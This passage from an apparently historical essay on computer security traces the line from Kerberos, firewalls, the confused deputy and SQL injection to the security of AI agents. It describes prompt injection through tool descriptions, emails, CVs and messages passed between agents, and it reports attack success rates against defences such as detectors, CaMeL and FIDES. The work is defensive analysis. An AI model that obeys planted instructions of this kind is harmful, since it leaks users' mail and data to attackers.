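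Backes and Schunter (2006), in *From Absence of Certain Vulnerabilities towards Security Proofs*, called the intruder model the de facto standard for formal analysis. They accepted that it was good at finding flaws but doubted that it could prove the absence of every attack, because it idealizes encryption. Rescorla and Korver (2003) adopted the same intruder in the Internet's own guidelines, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*. They told protocol designers to assume that the attacker controls almost everything between the two ends, but that the computers at the ends have not been compromised.

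### Logging in with tickets

MIT's Project Athena put Needham and Schroeder's approach into daily use for 5,000 users, 650 workstations and 65 servers. Whoever sat at an Athena workstation had complete control of it, so a server could not rely on the workstation to identify its user. Steiner, Neuman and Schiller (1988), in *Kerberos*, described the project's solution, in which a central service confirms each user's identity to the servers.

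1. Maya types her username. The workstation sends it to the authentication server and asks for a ticket to the ticket-granting service, which issues tickets for everything else.
2. The authentication server creates a random session key and puts a copy in the ticket, which only the ticket-granting service can decrypt. It sends the workstation the ticket and another copy of the key, all encrypted with a key derived from Maya's password.
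3. Maya types her password. The workstation uses it to decrypt the reply, then erases it.
4. The workstation asks the ticket-granting service for a mail ticket. It sends the first ticket and an authenticator, which contains Maya's name, the workstation's address and the time, encrypted with the session key. The service returns a mail ticket and a new session key.
5. The workstation sends the mail ticket and a fresh authenticator to the mail server. The server decrypts the ticket, finds the new key inside and uses it to read the authenticator. If the details match, Maya gets her mail. The server can prove its own identity by using the new key in its reply.

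With Kerberos, a user types her password once, and it never crosses the network. Each ticket works for only one service, and the first ticket expires after eight hours. These time limits reduce the damage from theft. Under the 1978 Needham-Schroeder protocol, an intruder with a stolen session key could impersonate its owner indefinitely. *Authentication Revisited* responded to critics who had noticed this weakness.

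In *Limitations of the Kerberos Authentication System*, Bellovin and Merritt (1990) pointed out that an eavesdropper could record the reply in step 2 and use it to check guesses at Maya's password. They also noted that MIT had designed Kerberos for a person at a keyboard. A program that runs unattended has to keep its key on the machine, where an intruder may find it. Bellovin and Merritt still expected Kerberos to make almost any network significantly more secure.

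Agents have also brought back the "proxy problem" of letting a server use other services on a user's behalf. Maya, for example, might want a program on another machine to fetch her files from the file server. Steiner and colleagues had no solution to this problem. They also considered organizations that vouch for one another's users. At the end of a long chain, a server would receive only "A says that B says that C says" as evidence of who the user is, which is worth nothing unless everyone in the chain is trustworthy.

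### Firewalls and slow repairs

Programmers had to modify each application to use Kerberos. A firewall, which is a gateway that blocks unwanted traffic between an organization's network and the outside, required no such changes. Bellovin's 1989 paper suggested a gateway that rejects packets arriving from outside with a source address inside the network, though it didn't use the word "firewall".

Firewalls spread faster than repairs because an organization could protect all its machines at once, without waiting for manufacturers to fix them, which could take a long time. In October 1989 CERT attributed most of the Unix break-ins it had been working on to guessable or missing passwords, unpatched known flaws, and a file-transfer service that required no identification. Morris's attack took even longer to fix. When CERT warned about forged addresses in January 1995, Bellovin (1995) had to explain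 in *More on the new CERT advisory* that the attack was ten years old. According to a column in Network World, manufacturers generally tried to close the hole after a well-publicized attack in 1994, but did not add the further protection that Bellovin had proposed. Some systems instead added random amounts to the counter, which left the numbers in a fairly small range.

Source routing let a sender choose the path that replies would take, so an attacker using a false address could still receive them. By 2004 organizations commonly discarded source-routed packets at the network border, but this did not repair the machines inside, which might still accept them.

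A firewall does little against an insider or an outsider who has taken over a machine inside. It also has to let some traffic through. Firewalls generally blocked finger queries, which returned details about users that could help people guess passwords, but Bellovin noted that companies' websites often published the same details.

In a 2004 message, *Packet anonymity is the problem?*, Donelan asked whether a generation of firewalls had distracted people from insecure systems. The message quoted Bellovin's reply to those who wanted to redesign the network, which was that roads and getaway cars don't cause bank robberies and "the flaws are in the banks". This is a fair criticism of relying on firewalls alone. But an administrator in 1995 could not rewrite a manufacturer's operating system, and a firewall at least reduced the number of people who could reach the system's flaws.

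In the 2010s many organizations adopted "zero trust" designs, which give no special treatment to connections from inside the network. Each service checks who is making a request and whether that person may do what they ask. This is complete mediation applied between machines, and Athena had worked in a similar way since the 1980s. The name is an exaggeration, since everyone still has to trust the service that verifies identities and the software on their own devices.

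Those devices became a larger part of the problem as encryption improved. In *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, a draft for Internet engineers, Arkko and Farrell (2020) argued that the old assumption about the attacker was still valid but no longer enough. Attackers had moved to easier targets, including the computers at each end of a connection and the companies that supply them. Even carefully run app stores frequently distributed malware.

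### Tools that come with instructions

Connecting an agent to an outside tool raises all these problems again. Suppose the owner of the agent that answers Priya's email adds a timetable tool that another company runs and offers through MCP. The agent's model reads the company's description of the tool before using it, so a dishonest company could add an instruction to include the user's recent emails in every query.

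The sentence could also change how the agent uses tools from other companies. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on a year of test attacks against deployed agents, includes malicious servers that override the behaviour of trusted ones. Microsoft calls this kind of supply-chain attack novel because earlier ones delivered malicious code, whereas this one can work through descriptions alone. The label is reasonable if the comparison is with conventional software. A programmer reads a tool's documentation while writing a program, but changing the documentation later doesn't affect how the finished program runs.

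An agent's tools can also change after they are approved. An owner might read the timetable tool's description, find it harmless and approve it, and the company might rewrite it a week later. Microsoft recommends version pinning, which means recording the approved version and rejecting any other until a person has reviewed it. This works well for an add-on that runs on the owner's computer. It is weaker for a remote tool, because the company can change what its server does while keeping the description the same.

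Some malicious tools are much more conventional. OpenClaw has a marketplace where strangers offer add-ons called skills. Microsoft reports that the marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, including programs that posed as trading bots and stole login details. Attackers were using it much as they had used app stores, though we can't tell how likely a user was to install a bad add-on without knowing the total number. Scanning and signatures are useful, but a signature only identifies the publisher, who may be the attacker.

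MCP software has had ordinary flaws as well. According to Microsoft, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities gained 99 entries for MCP-related software in 2025. These entries record published flaws, not attacks, and the total would rise if more researchers looked for flaws, even if the software were no worse. Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024, so there is no earlier full year for comparison. The figure is still a reason not to treat MCP security as entirely a question of misleading text. Bellovin had similarly concluded by 2004 that buggy code caused most Internet security problems, although he had deliberately set such bugs aside in his 1989 paper to study the protocols.

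### Who is the agent?

An agent often needs permission to use its owner's accounts, which the owner may grant with an access token, a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password. If the token carries the owner's identity and full permissions, the mail provider cannot tell whether the owner or the agent sent a message, and the agent can do far more than answer Priya. This is the proxy problem that the designers of Kerberos left unsolved. A token that works only for certain actions and expires soon would limit the damage, as Kerberos tickets did, but somebody still has to decide which actions the task requires.

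An agent that works overnight must store its tokens somewhere, which is the other weakness that Bellovin and Merritt described. Microsoft reports that more than 1,800 exposed OpenClaw installations were leaking keys and login details within the first week. Attackers could use these credentials without deceiving a model, since a stolen token generally works for whoever holds it.

Identity gets harder to establish when agents give work to other agents. A coordinating agent might assume a message is from the accounts agent because it arrives at the step where that agent usually reports. A compromised agent could then send a message at that step, claim to be the accounts agent and ask for wider permissions. Trusting a message because of its place in a workflow repeats the mistake of trusting a network address. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic credentials when its owner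 sets it up, and rejecting any role an agent merely claims to have.

Separate credentials would also allow logs to record both the agent and its owner. The logs would still omit the author of a planted instruction unless the software recorded where the agent's instructions came from.

### What a verified name proves

The labels below compare an agent with a conventional program that uses remote services and add-ons.

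| Threat | Label | What authentication or signing can do |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor's server poses as the timetable company | Inherited | Stop it, if the software checks the server's key |
| An add-on steals login details | Inherited | Identify the publisher, but not the publisher's intentions |
| A thief uses a stolen token | Inherited | Little, unless the token has expired or also requires a secret key |
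| A company changes its tool after approval | Amplified, because new wording can now redirect the agent's other tools | Reveal that a signed file has changed, but not whether the change is harmful |
| One agent claims another's role | Amplified, because a plausible sentence may now be enough | Stop the false claim, but not a genuine agent that someone has misled |
| A tool's description contains hostile instructions | New | Show which company supplied the description |

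Authentication almost completely solves the problem of impostors, but it does much less to protect an agent from what a genuine tool returns. Suppose a stranger's email tells the agent to forward the whole mailbox. A genuine mail tool that is working properly will return that email, because its job is to return whatever people have sent, and a secure connection only ensures that the instruction arrives intact.

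Bellovin (2004) had made a similar point about people in *TCP/IP Security Retrospective*, arguing that authentication is useless unless someone checks the result against a source they know to be good. The first phishing attempt Bellovin knew of claimed to come from paypa1.com, with the numeral 1 in place of the final "l", and it really did come from there. An agent's scaffold can do this check better than most people because software compares names character by character, but it can only check the names it has. A timetable company on the approved list may also publish passengers' comments, and the company's certificate doesn't identify who wrote them.

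Signing the content itself would help with some of this. Bellovin preferred to replace Hesiod's approach with DNSSEC, which puts digital signatures on name records so a recipient can check a record even after several servers have passed it on. If Priya signed her messages the same way, an agent's software could recognize her words after another agent had copied them in full into the team's notes. A summary would break the signature because the wording would be different. An attacker who had taken over Priya's computer could also send harmful messages with valid signatures.

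Needham and Schroeder's assumption that the computer at each end is secure also fails in a different way for agents. In 1988, the worm compromised computers with a message to the finger program, but it relied on an error that a programmer could remove. An agent has to let the content of Priya's message affect what it does, or it could not answer her question about trains. Even if its owner verifies where every message came from, the owner still needs separate limits on what the agent may send out. The timetable company needs only the station names and the time of travel, so a monitor could block the agent from sending it anything else, even if the company has proved its identity.

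## Confused deputies and injected instructions, from 1988 to prompt injection

A program can misuse its authority even when every user, machine and message is genuine. The best-known example comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) presents it as a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier.

### The compiler and the billing file

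Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory called SYSX. The compiler wrote statistics on which language features people used to STAT, a file in that directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in SYSX. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file named BILL. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.

1. A user ran the compiler and named BILL as the file for the debugging output.
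2. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to files in SYSX, and it could.
4. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records, which were lost.

The user had no right to change BILL, but the operating system never checked the user's rights. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain that the system checks whether the compiler can write to the billing file, and the check succeeds. Complete mediation, which means checking every request, does not help here because each check concerns the wrong party.

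Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject files outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject anything in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. Rejecting BILL by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have to update a list of forbidden names whenever someone added a file. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the staff gave the compiler an extra permission. Nobody could have noticed without examining every place where the compiler wrote to a file.

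The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, and it could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between the two. Some programs soon needed more than two sources, and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

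Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, which the compiler would use to write the output. A user who cannot write to BILL would have no capability for it, and so could not pass one. The compiler would not need to inspect file names or work out whose permission applies, because the user would supply the permission with the request.

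Hardy reported that systems built this way were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. His employer, Key Logic, had developed such a system, so his assessment is not neutral. The explanation of what went wrong at Tymshare does not depend on this claim about size.

### Programs that act for strangers

Unlike Tymshare's compiler, which served customers with accounts, a website's software serves anyone who visits. It usually has far more power over the company's database than any visitor should have. A browser is also a deputy, since it may be logged in to its user's bank while it runs a script from a page the user has never seen before.

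Browsers handle this partly through the same-origin policy, which generally stops a script on one site's page from reading data that belongs to another site. The browser compares the protocol, host name and port number of the two addresses, so it does not have to judge whether the script looks malicious. The policy is weaker at stopping requests. A page can often make the browser send a request to another site, and the browser may attach the user's login to it, much as the compiler used its own permission to open BILL. Websites commonly defend themselves by requiring requests to include a secret value that only their own pages contain. This works a little like a capability, because the request has to carry evidence of its authority.

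Another problem arises when a website builds a database command out of a visitor's words. Suppose a timetable site uses SQL, the standard language for database commands, and inserts whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks:

`SELECT departure FROM trains WHERE station = '...'`

This works for Leeds but not for King's Cross. The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the station's name, tries to read "s Cross" as part of the command, and reports an error. In SQL injection, an attacker exploits this deliberately by following the apostrophe with words that the database accepts as a command. The database runs that command with the website's authority, which may cover every record it holds.

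A prepared statement prevents this by sending the command and the visitor's words separately. The website first sends the command with a placeholder:

`SELECT departure FROM trains WHERE station = ?`

The database interprets this command before it receives the station's name. It then only compares the name with those in its records, so it treats an apostrophe, and anything after it, as part of the name.

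Prepared statements do not solve Hardy's problem. If a visitor types someone else's booking number, a prepared statement will fetch that person's booking unless the website also checks that the visitor is allowed to see it. Similarly, the compiler at Tymshare correctly treated BILL as a file name, not a command. Reading data as instructions and using authority for the wrong person are separate faults, and an agent can have both.

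### Why a model has no prepared statement

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A database can handle commands and values separately, and prepared statements rely on that separation. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Developers can put markers around untrusted text, but the markers are also tokens, and training only makes the model more likely to treat the marked text as data.

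In one of the article's examples, a recruiter's system asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. An applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. No punctuation mark can force the model to keep the recruiter's question separate from the applicant's sentence. David C concluded that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection, and warned against products that claim to "stop" it.

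The article recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limiting what it can do. One rule it favours is to reduce a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing. This resembles Tymshare's method of choosing between two authorities. The rule is safe but restrictive. Priya has no right to send mail from the user's account, so an agent that had read her question about trains could not send her the answer.

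The comparison also has support, some of it from David C. In both prompt injection and SQL injection, a system treats somebody's data as an instruction. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few sites had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins, and David C fears that AI applications will follow the same course.

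*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses prepared statements as an example of the separation that agents need. It also conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a model's own attempts to separate instructions from data. The two positions are closer than they seem, because both put the dependable protection outside the model. The comparison with SQL can mislead developers into looking for a prepared statement inside the model. It is more useful for designing the surrounding software, which can sometimes set an agent's steps before any untrusted text arrives.

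### Teaching models to resist

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions that appear in emails, web pages and other material it reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested 13 models, mostly from 2025. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. An attack generally counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and left it out of its final reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

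These percentages do not measure how often real attacks succeed, because participants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers seldom have. But at a success rate of 0.5 percent, an attacker still has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 139 independent attempts. Successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants do not seem to have been running out of ideas. The organizers have since repeated the competition, as late as August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

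Newer models do very well on older tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any added defence, and only 1.5 percent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. But those attacks were fixed in advance. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model also resisted every attack selected from an existing benchmark, but when the researchers generated new cases, 17.5 percent succeeded. The new cases succeeded equally often against SecAlign 70B, which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection. The percentages in this experiment are all multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with only 40 cases, so small differences mean little.

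Attackers who adapt to a defence can succeed much more often. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users trying to get forbidden answers, and allowed themselves plenty of computing power. Most of the defences were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, but most failed more than 90 percent of the time against the tailored attacks. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against two of them, one that marks which text is trusted and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95 percent of the time. These results show what a determined attacker can achieve, but not how many attackers would make the effort.

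### Detectors

Before the agent's model reads a tool's results, a detector removes anything in them that looks like an injected instruction. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested several detectors against an automated attacker. The attacker, another language model, had six rounds per target to improve an injection and was given only how often each version had worked.

One detector, PIGuard, blocked every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28 percent of the time. PIGuard also removed harmless text that the agent needed. As a result, when nobody was attacking, the agent completed 43.9 percent of its tasks with the detector and 66.7 percent without it.

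Attacks worked best when the user had told the agent to take its tasks from someone else's text, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 54.2 percent of such cases, but in only 17.3 percent of cases where the user had specified the whole task. A detector looks for text that reads like an instruction, but every entry on a to-do list reads like one, so the detector has little basis for telling injected entries from legitimate ones.

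Some detectors are less disruptive. In *The Devil is in the Context*, a detector called PromptArmor let through 7.5 percent of the new attacks while the agent completed 90 percent of its tasks. Another detector, based on the DeBERTa language model, would look equally good by attack rate alone because it let through the same share, but it cut task completion to 40 percent.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 try to keep an agent safe even if an attacker's text misleads its model. One of them, CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses one model to plan and another to read. If the user asks it to answer Priya's email about which train arrives before noon, the first model plans the steps and the second reads the email.

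1. The planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch Priya's email, find the destination in it, look up trains, choose one that arrives before noon, and reply to Priya.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, extracts the destination. The interpreter stores the answer as a value.
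4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they describe data and do not grant authority as Hardy's capabilities do.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It could refuse to send Priya anything that she is not allowed to read.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox, only the reading model receives it. That model might return the wrong destination, but it cannot add a step to the program. This design is the closest thing agents have to a prepared statement, because the interpreter has the whole plan before the data arrives, and the data can only supply missing values or choose between branches already in the plan.

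*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that plans one step at a time and labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. When a tool returns untrusted text, the planning model receives only the name of a variable that holds it. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner can have a separate model check for a request and restrict its output to yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has that model extract the details into another variable, which it passes to the calendar tool without reading. A dishonest sender could still put a false meeting in the calendar, but a single yes or no is too short to carry instructions to the planner.

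The planner can also open a variable and read the text. After that, FIDES treats everything the planner does as untrusted, and its policy blocks consequential actions such as payments. Because the planner opens few variables, labels spread more slowly than they would if the planner read everything.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. A fixed set of attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, none succeeded. Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed 75 percent of office tasks and 98.8 percent of banking tasks, while FIDES completed 59 percent and 52.5 percent. An ordinary agent under similar policy checks completed only about 37 percent of each, so hiding untrusted text recovered some of the tasks lost to the checks.

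FIDES was supposed to block some of the tasks that the agent could no longer complete. Several banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, and a system that keeps untrusted text from influencing decisions should block the payments in those instructions.

### The price of protection

*AutoDojo* allows a direct comparison of several defences. These results are for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, a 2026 model vulnerable enough to show differences between the defences.

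| Defence | Method | Tasks completed with no attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.5% | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| Reminder | Restates the user's request | 89.5% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 45.6% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| DataFilter | Removes instructions from tool results | 91.2% | 2.3% | 14.7% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls to those the request needs | 78.9% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
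| CaMeL | Plans before reading | 38.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The adaptive attacks did worse than the fixed ones when there was no defence, partly because the attacker had to produce something different from every attack it started with. A more patient attacker might well succeed more often than the last column shows. Still, rewording an attack helped it get past DataFilter, which tries to recognize instructions, but made almost no difference against CaMeL, which does not need to recognize them. Adaptive attacks on CaMeL succeeded between 0 and 1.8 percent of the time across the five models that Ma and colleagues tested.

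CaMeL also had the lowest task completion in the table. Most of its failures in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues happened because it had to plan before seeing any data. If Priya's email says "please copy in Sam", CaMeL cannot add Sam unless the plan already allowed for it.

Stronger models write better plans. On a set of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Before testing, they added descriptions of what each tool returns, which a planner needs if it cannot see the results. But in *The Devil is in the Context*, from November 2026, CaMeL still completed only 27.5 percent of its tasks, while letting through 2.5 percent of the new attacks.

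CaMeL is also slower and more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, for the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input and 2.73 times as much output as an undefended agent, using a 2024 version of GPT-4o. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes the delay to writing the program, regenerating it after errors and calling the reading model.

Agents that work through a screen are harder to protect this way. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that FIDES hid so much that its planner could not determine what was on the screen. The researchers let the planner query the screen with yes-or-no questions, but they also limited the number of steps because enough answers can reveal what FIDES hid. Another approach is to give the planner the rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Prudentia, a planner that predicts which actions the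 policy will block, looks for alternatives, and can prompt the user to vouch for a particular piece of data.

### When the data is the attack

Keeping instructions apart from data does not protect an agent from false data. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) disguised untrusted data as trusted details, such as the name of a comment's author. Defences that kept the success rate of injected instructions below 1 percent let through up to half of these attacks. This is Hardy's problem again, because the agent does the task its user requested but uses a detail that an attacker chose.

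The separation can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. All three agents used CaMeL. An instruction planted in the database passed through the first two agents as data, but the coordinator put the summary containing it into the request to the third agent. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

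Each agent had followed its rules, as the two machines in McCullough's example did, and the fault appeared only when they were connected. The repair again resembles a prepared statement. Agents send instructions in one channel and data from tools in another, and the receiving planner gets only the instructions. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. The tests used fixed attacks, and the researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies to test the separation alone.

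### Old and new parts of prompt injection

To label these threats, compare an agent with a conventional program that handles strangers' data, such as the timetable website.

The confused deputy is an inherited threat when a tool uses its own authority to act on whatever name it receives. A mail tool that can open every mailbox in a company and opens whichever one the agent names has the same flaw as Tymshare's compiler. The same repair also works. The user passes the agent a capability for one mailbox, and the tool accepts nothing else.

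The threat is greater when one agent has access to its owner's mail, files and payments, because a stranger who fools the agent may reach all three, rather than only a database as with the timetable website. More people can also try, since an attack may need only a plausible sentence in an email and no knowledge of SQL. Capabilities and least privilege still limit the damage.

Prompt injection itself is new. A conventional mail program may store, search and display a sentence asking for the whole mailbox, but it will not carry out the request. The defence that removes SQL injection has no equivalent inside a language model, which is another reason to treat the mechanism as different. CaMeL provides a partial equivalent outside the model, for tasks whose steps a planner can write in advance. One of the banking tasks in these tests tells the agent to read a landlord's notices and "follow the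 instructions precisely". No planner can write those steps before reading the notices, so the agent's safety depends on how far its owner trusts the landlord and on whether the landlord really wrote the notices.

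## Which earlier classifications of computer threats stayed useful

The phrase "confused deputy" appeared in a 1976 table of operating-system flaws, twelve years before Norm Hardy's article about the Tymshare compiler. The table came from one of the first serious attempts to classify such flaws. Since then, people have classified flaws, incidents, design concerns and attackers' behavior in many ways. A few of these schemes are in daily use, and most of the others matter mainly because later schemes built on them.

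### Two flaw studies of the 1970s

The 1976 table came from RISOS (Research in Secured Operating Systems), a project at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory. Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976), in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, wrote for the people who ran government computer centres. They studied two operating systems because federal agencies used them widely, and a third, TENEX, because someone had already analyzed its security in detail. They sorted the flaws into seven classes:

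- Incomplete parameter validation: the system does not fully check what a program passes to it.
- Inconsistent parameter validation: two routines check the same thing by different rules.
- Implicit sharing of confidential data: information stays where another user can read it.
- Asynchronous validation: something changes between the check and the use.
- Inadequate identification, authentication or authorization.
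- Violable prohibition or limit: the system has a limit but does not enforce it.
- Exploitable logic error: other mistakes that a user can turn to advantage.

In one example of inconsistent validation, the routine for granting access to a file accepted a user name containing a blank, but the routines for changing or deleting that permission treated the blank as an error. An owner could therefore grant access and be unable to withdraw it, even though each routine checked its input thoroughly by its own rules.

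Abbott and colleagues listed the confused deputy under incomplete validation. Their example was a system routine that checked requests made directly by a user but not those made through another routine. This classification suggests adding checks, which would not have helped Tymshare, where the operating system checked the wrong party's rights. A flaw can fit its class reasonably well and still need a different repair from the one the class suggests.

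The other project, Protection Analysis, was more ambitious. Bisbey and Hollingworth's *Protection Analysis* aimed to make the search for flaws depend as little as possible on the searcher's skill. *Pattern-Directed Protection Evaluation*, by Carlstedt, Bisbey and Popek, proposed to do this with "patterns", formalized descriptions of types of error. The team collected more than 100 errors from six operating systems and reduced its initial ten classes to four: leaks across a boundary, missing checks, confusion over names, and operations in the wrong order.

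The method never worked as intended. *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, a 2005 taxonomy of coding errors, attributes this to an incomplete procedure for turning errors into patterns, which made the technique impossible to automate properly. The team that developed the method also never published its collection of errors, and the collection no longer existed by 1990. The secrecy was understandable because many of the flaws were in working systems, and RISOS withheld details for the same reason. But outsiders could not check or extend a classification without seeing the cases behind it.

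### Fifty published flaws

Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, documented 50 flaws that were already public. They considered the examples as important as the classes, because "an unpopulated taxonomy teaches us little". They recorded how and when each flaw entered the system, and where in the system it was.

How a flaw entered matters because code reviews catch honest mistakes better than they catch sabotage. Of the 50 flaws, 32 were inadvertent, 10 were malicious, and 8 were intentional but not malicious, such as a maintenance feature that also let intruders in. Thirty-eight of the flaws entered during development, 3 during maintenance, and 9 while the system was in operation. Landwehr and colleagues chose old, well-documented cases and warned readers not to generalize from them, so these numbers cannot show that most flaws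 are accidents.

The classes for location aged worst. Seven of them covered parts of the operating system and held 35 of the flaws. All application software shared a single class, which held one flaw. Landwehr and colleagues could see that flaws in networks and applications were becoming more important, but they had few examples. The web then produced enormous numbers of them, including SQL injection flaws. In 2005, *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, written for builders of code-checking tools, called the existing suitable taxonomies "sadly out-of-date".

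The 1994 paper also raised the question of what counts as a flaw, which no list of classes can settle because the answer depends on the system's security policy. Letting users install their own programs is a flaw in an air traffic control system, but forbidding it on a personal computer would be absurd. Anyone classifying flaws therefore needs to know the policy as well as the code.

### Howard's 4,299 incidents

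John Howard sorted incidents instead of flaws. *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995* (Howard, 1997) uses the records of CERT, the response team founded after the Morris worm. Howard reconstructed 4,567 reported incidents from those records, or 4,299 after he removed 268 false alarms. *Security Incidents on the Internet* (Howard, 1998) summarizes the results.

The classification follows an attack from beginning to end. An attacker uses a tool to gain access, which produces a result that serves an objective. For example, a hacker might use a password-guessing program to get into an account and copy files, in order to gain status. Defenders can stop the attack at any of these steps.

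| Step | Howard's classes | What the CERT records contained |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Hackers, spies, terrorists, corporate raiders, professional criminals, vandals | Very little |
| Tool | Eight, from typed commands to programs spread over many machines | A tool in 18% of incidents |
| Access | The vulnerability, the kind of unauthorized access or use, and what it reached | A specific vulnerability in 45% |
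| Result | Corruption or disclosure of information, theft of service, denial of service | A result in 10% |
| Objective | Status, political gain, financial gain, damage | Very little |

About 89 percent of the incidents involved unauthorized access. Intruders gained complete control of a machine in 28 percent of all incidents and got into an ordinary account in 24 percent, while 38 percent were unsuccessful attempts. Problems with passwords appeared in 22 percent and sendmail in 10 percent. Reported incidents grew by between 41 and 62 percent a year until 1994 and then fell slightly. Reported incidents other than denial of service grew more slowly than the Internet.

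Howard estimated that a typical host was involved in an incident at most about once in 45 years, which was a useful corrective to the anecdotes of the time. Individual attacks were much harder to count. The estimate for 1995 ranged from 40,000 to 2.5 million attacks, depending on which military study the reporting rate came from.

The table probably has gaps because, as Howard suggested, CERT's staff recorded what their job required, such as the vulnerability and the level of access. They could usually help a site recover without knowing whether the intruder was a spy or a vandal. Staff also used different words for the same attack, so Howard had to assign most of the classes afterwards, a process so laborious that Howard called it "essentially unrepeatable". Howard and Longstaff later worked with CERT staff on a common language for incidents, though they expected organizations to keep using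 their own terms.

### Four schemes in current use

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list, begun in 1999, that hardly classifies flaws but gives each known one a number, a short description and references. Before then, two security products might report the same flaw under different names, and a customer could not easily tell. The sendmail testing feature that the Morris worm used is CVE-1999-0095, although it was more than ten years old when the list began. Microsoft's count of flaws in MCP-related software came from this list. People who assign the numbers still have to decide whether one mistake copied into two products is one flaw or two, but they don't have to agree on what kind of mistake it is.

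CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) classifies kinds of weakness. *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration* proposed extending the idea of CVE to tools that examine code, whose makers also lacked shared names. The first version of CWE appeared in 2006, and it now has more than 900 entries for weaknesses such as SQL injection. MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains CWE, lists the 1994 taxonomy among CWE's sources, along with a 1995 study of how to use the work from Protection Analysis. The 1970s classes were therefore eventually used in the kind of automated tools their creators had wanted.

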